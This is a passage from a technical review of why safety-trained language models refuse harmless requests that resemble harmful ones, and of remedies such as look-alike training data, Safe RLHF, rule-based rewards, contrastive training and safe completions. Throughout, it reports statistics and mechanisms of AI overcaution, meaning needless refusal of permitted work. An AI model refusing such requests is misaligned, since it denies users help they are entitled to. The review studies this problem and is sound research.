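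To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from harmful training requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each cleaned-up request three times, moving further from the original each time. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on the harmful requests, paired with refusals, and on ordinary requests, paired with answers. Its refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests rose from under 4% to 71%. It refused 45% of the versions least like the training data.

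This is good evidence that refusals spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful training examples. It is weaker evidence about the role of particular words, because the most distant versions were also vaguer and often left out details that could look suspicious. In a parallel test, before the researchers had trained Llama 2, it refused 22% of the cleaned-up requests and 3% of the vaguest versions.

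### Evidence from inside the models

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked refusals while fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As the models refused harmful requests more often, they also refused more harmless ones that resembled them, such as a question about eliminating jobs at one's company. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms.

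The researchers then estimated how much training on one request changes the model's predictions for another. The effect between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes stayed strong throughout training, so a model that learned to refuse the harmful requests also learned to refuse the look-alikes. They measured this on only 25 requests of each kind.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even when its training data includes correct answers to such requests. Refusals are repetitive, so training on harmful examples changes the model in much the same direction each time, and the effects add up. In Llama 2, that direction was closer to the change that would teach the model to refuse a harmless look-alike than to the change that would teach it to answer.

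Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of requests, layer by layer. Harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them formed distinct groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more and more in later layers. The model may therefore encode the difference but fail to use it. But the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so the overlap doesn't prove that the later layers have lost the information.

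*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared correct and needless refusals in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Correct refusals had much the same internal pattern whatever the task. Needless refusals differed from task to task, and their internal representations lay close to those of requests the model answered. For example, a refused request to judge the sentiment of a violent sentence lay near other sentiment tasks. If this holds for other models, collecting harmless translation requests that resemble harmful ones may do little to reduce needless refusals in summarising, so a developer should collect such requests for every task its product supports.

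These accounts are compatible, because Bai and colleagues explain why training rewards refusing, and the 2026 studies explain which harmless requests a model is likely to refuse. Lu and colleagues found a strong link between needless refusals and harmful requests, while Maskey and colleagues found needless refusals closer to answered requests for the same task. Both findings can be right, because Lu's team measured the effects of training and Maskey's team measured internal states. Most of this work used supervised fine-tuning or finished models, with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is only indirect evidence about RLHF in much larger models.

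### More helpfulness data and harmless look-alikes

The cheapest remedy is to change the mixture of prompts. Anthropic partly solved its problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which required no new comparisons. However, this may reduce needless refusals only by making the model answer more harmful requests. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to those it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals.

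The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons matters less for a larger reward model. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the weight on harmlessness comparisons by ten lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but only 1.5% in the largest.

Training on harmless look-alikes paired with helpful answers is a more precise remedy, because it shows the model how to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on just 500 examples, of which 200 were harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 look-alikes. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 26% to 66%. On OKTest, a set of look-alikes from a source not used in training, the share rose from 76% to 92%. The model's safety score stayed at 96% on JailbreakBench, a test of 100 harmful requests, but fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on a second set of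 harmful requests.

Look-alikes helped less in Lu and colleagues' experiments than in Chen's. After 250 of them were added to 21,000 other examples, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, but Llama 3 did not improve. The effect may have been smaller because look-alikes made up about 1% of Lu's data, compared with a fifth of Chen's.

It also seems to help if the look-alikes match the harmful examples. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless requests, derived from their harmful training data, with about 22,000 ordinary ones. In one test, a Llama 3 model refused 57% of everyday prompts after training with the ordinary requests and 21% after training with the matched ones. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their level before safety training, but their own results contradict this, because the model had originally refused only 5%. The matched version was also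 less safe than the other version, complying with 8% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.4%, though the original model had complied with 86%.

The comparison probably makes the matched data look better than it is. The version trained with ordinary requests refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that training run went badly wrong. Lu's models learned from a similar number of ordinary examples and still answered most look-alikes on nearly every test.

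GPT-4o wrote part of the training text in all three studies, so none of them used human feedback alone. Human annotators could write these examples instead, and a team that uses RLHF could add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to its comparisons and its reinforcement learning prompts.

### Separate scores for help and harm

An annotator who compares a dangerous but useful answer with a polite refusal has to weigh usefulness against safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) avoided this by having annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, after marking whether each answer was safe in 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

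A reward model then learns to score helpfulness, $R$, and a separate cost model learns to score harm, $C$, with harmful answers above 0 and safe ones below. The goal of training is

$$\max\ \operatorname{mean}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{mean}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice the language model is trained to maximise $R - \lambda C$. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the model is safe enough.

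Lowering the safety weight $\lambda$ during training can prevent needless refusals, because a high weight rewards extra safety even when an answer is already harmless. Suppose training maximizes $R - \lambda C$, and a full answer to a harmless question has $R = 2$ and $C = -1$, while a refusal has $R = 0$ and $C = -3$ because saying nothing is even safer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the answer scores 2.5 and the refusal 1.5. With $\lambda = 2$, the answer scores 4 and the refusal 6. The model learns to refuse this question whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.

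After Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also judged the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, or about 89% of comparisons won on the usual scale. The researchers also tested seven fixed weights, using GPT-4 as the judge. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, while moderate weights improved both, though less than the adjustable weight did.

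The experiment didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. A model that people find much more helpful probably doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The limit applies only to the average cost. If $d$ is 0, nine safe answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one very harmful answer with a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet even this average limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs and one that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

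Safe RLHF still learns from people's judgements, so it remains RLHF in the strict sense. Its main cost is the extra annotation.

### Rule-based rewards

When a safety policy changes, a developer may have to pay annotators to judge old examples again. OpenAI's rule-based rewards avoid most of this work by having a model apply the policy. Mu and colleagues divided the policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with the request". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then rank the combinations for each type of request. When a request should be refused, a brief apology and refusal is ideal, a refusal with a lecture is worse, and providing the forbidden help is worst.

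The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. Suppose that for a dangerous request $R_{\text{help}}$ is 2 for full instructions, 0.7 for a refusal with a lecture and 0.5 for a polite refusal. A weight of −4 on forbidden help and −1.2 on criticism changes the totals to −2, −0.5 and 0.5, which is the right order. The researchers fitted the weights automatically, using model-written replies of known quality. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

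Researchers who didn't know which model had written which reply then compared three models:

| Safety training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Annotators' judgements | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards scores highest on OpenAI's preferred summary measure, which averages the two columns in a way that penalises a low value in either. But the model without safety training also scores higher than the one trained on annotators' judgements, so the measure may not match a developer's priorities.

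The first column also makes the models look safer than they are. The test had 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for refusal, and the reported margins of error imply that the column covers both kinds. If all the forbidden content came in reply to the 70 harmful prompts, the rule-trained model complied with about 14% of them and the helpful-only model with about a third. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 4% of the rule-trained model's replies contained forbidden content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on annotators' judgements and 31% for the helpful-only model.

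Rule-based rewards therefore made the model somewhat less safe but led to far fewer needless refusals. They can also correct an existing reward model. When the researchers added the rules to one trained on outdated safety data, the resulting model was safer and refused about 10% fewer harmless requests. The method depends on a capable grader. The largest model they tried judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, and larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. The method is partly AI feedback because an AI grader supplies the safety reward, but unlike Constitutional AI, it gives the grader narrow questions instead of broad principles.

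### Contrastive training

If needless refusals arise because a model represents harmful requests and harmless look-alikes too similarly, a developer can try to separate the two before teaching the model to refuse. Before ordinary safety training, Lu and colleagues added a stage that adjusts roughly the first half of the network. It pulls the representations of 250 look-alikes together, does the same for 500 harmful requests, and pushes the two groups apart.

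With this extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench prompts instead of 34%, and its safety score hardly changed (94% against 95%). But an AI judge preferred its answers to those of the model without the extra stage only 46% of the time, and Llama 3's score on one science test fell from 45% to 39%.

The advantage over simply adding look-alikes is also uncertain. When Chen and colleagues repeated the method on Llama-2-7B, it beat plain fine-tuning with look-alikes on OR-Bench (73% against 66%). But it did slightly worse on three of the other four sets of look-alikes and scored about 3 points lower on a broad multiple-choice exam. The method competes with their own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

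Their method keeps the separation and, when the model is fine-tuned on a look-alike, removes the part of the update that lies along the directions shared by harmful examples. This gave the best or equal best result in 13 of 15 tests of over-refusal, with little change in general knowledge. Both methods use supervised examples rather than comparisons, so they are additions to RLHF, not forms of it. A team needs access to the model's internals and time to check for side effects, which is a reason to try better data first.

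### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request or refuse it. This works badly when the same question could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. In GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI replaced refusal training with a method that evaluates the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's short public account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, presents the method as an improvement on rule-based rewards.

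The method begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about OpenAI's safety policy. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply as

$$r = h \times s$$

The helpfulness score $h$ runs from 0 to 1 and counts either doing what the user asked or serving the user's wider goals, for example by suggesting a safe alternative. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation and somewhere between for a minor one. For a question with both innocent and dangerous uses, the scores might be:

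| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The model earns the most reward by giving general guidance. If the question is harmless, a full answer earns 1 × 1 = 1, while a bare refusal earns a tenth of that.

Multiplying the scores doesn't make safety an absolute limit, because a full answer with a minor violation might score 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, which beats the general guidance. If the safety scorer wrongly gave 0 to half of the full answers to one kind of harmless question, those answers would average 0.5, and the model would learn to give general guidance instead. A developer should therefore test the safety scorer on harmless questions before training against it.

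To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models resembling o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, but different types of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, more than half of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI judge graded each answer for safety and, if it was safe, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

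| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Unclear | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

Harmless prompts are the relevant test of over-refusal, and the gain on them was small. The large gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence about needless refusals, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety information 2 and a concrete alternative 3. A model therefore gains a point or two just by declining more constructively. Helpfulness scores also don't show how often either model refused.

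Human reviewers largely confirmed the AI judge's results. Three to five reviewers compared the controlled pair's answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

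The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the AI judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model's safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. But the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the other controlled model on malicious requests for illicit help, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

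OpenAI had also changed its policy. The earlier policy required models to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new one forbids answers that would materially help someone do harm, so a general overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. Some of the improvement may come from the new policy rather than the reward formula, and a developer could adopt the policy without changing its reinforcement learning.

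Safe-completion training relies at least partly on AI feedback, because a model that applies the written policy supplies the safety score. GPT-5's results on Health-ORSC-Bench show that this training did not end over-refusal.

### Whether safety and helpfulness must trade off

When a model can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes, refusing more of the harmful requests means refusing more of the look-alikes too. Suppose it gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above a threshold. Look-alikes average 0 and harmful requests average 1, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To refuse 95% of the harmful requests, the model must refuse 74% of the look-alikes. If it refuses only 80% of the harmful requests, it still refuses 44% of the look-alikes. But if training moves the averages three standard deviations apart, the model can refuse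 95% of the harmful requests and only 9% of the look-alikes. Changing the mixture of prompts mostly moves the threshold, while matched look-alikes and contrastive training can increase the separation.

Several experiments on small models improved both measures. All the figures for look-alikes below come from OKTest:

| Method and model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
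| Fine-tuning with look-alikes, Llama-2-13B (Chen and colleagues) | 96% → 97% | 72% → 94% |
| Contrastive training with corrected updates, Gemma-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 90% → 97% | 64% → 87% |
| Contrastive training, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Lu and colleagues) | 72% → 81% | 75% → 86% |
| Contrastive training, Llama-3-8B (Lu and colleagues) | 93% → 91% | 89% → 92% |

Chen starts from the original chat models, and Lu from models with ordinary safety training. The safety gain in the first row is one request out of 100, and the loss in the last row is within the margin of error for 938 requests. In these cases the methods reduced needless refusals with no clear change in safety. The evidence from larger models comes from OpenAI itself. Safe completions did better than refusal training on both safety and helpfulness in the human comparison, while rule-based rewards were less safe than training on annotators'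 judgements. A safer model therefore doesn't always have to refuse more, contrary to a common belief, but it does if the developer changes only the balance of the data.

Better training can't settle how a model should respond when a well-meaning user and a dangerous one send the same prompt. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested consulting the relevant standards and the manufacturer's data. That is safer than o3's full answer if the user is planning an attack, but less useful if the user is a licensed professional. Some developers reduce this conflict by verifying who the user is, as Anthropic does for biomedical and security work. For unverified users, the developer must still decide how much help to withhold from many people to hinder a few.

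*Say No Too Often* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on over-refusal, lists such unclear boundaries among the open problems. It adds that the right boundary differs between fields such as health care, finance and law, and that models with the same refusal rate can give users very different experiences. A developer therefore needs a written limit for each field before collecting comparisons or writing rules. Otherwise the annotators or the grader model will set the limit case by case.
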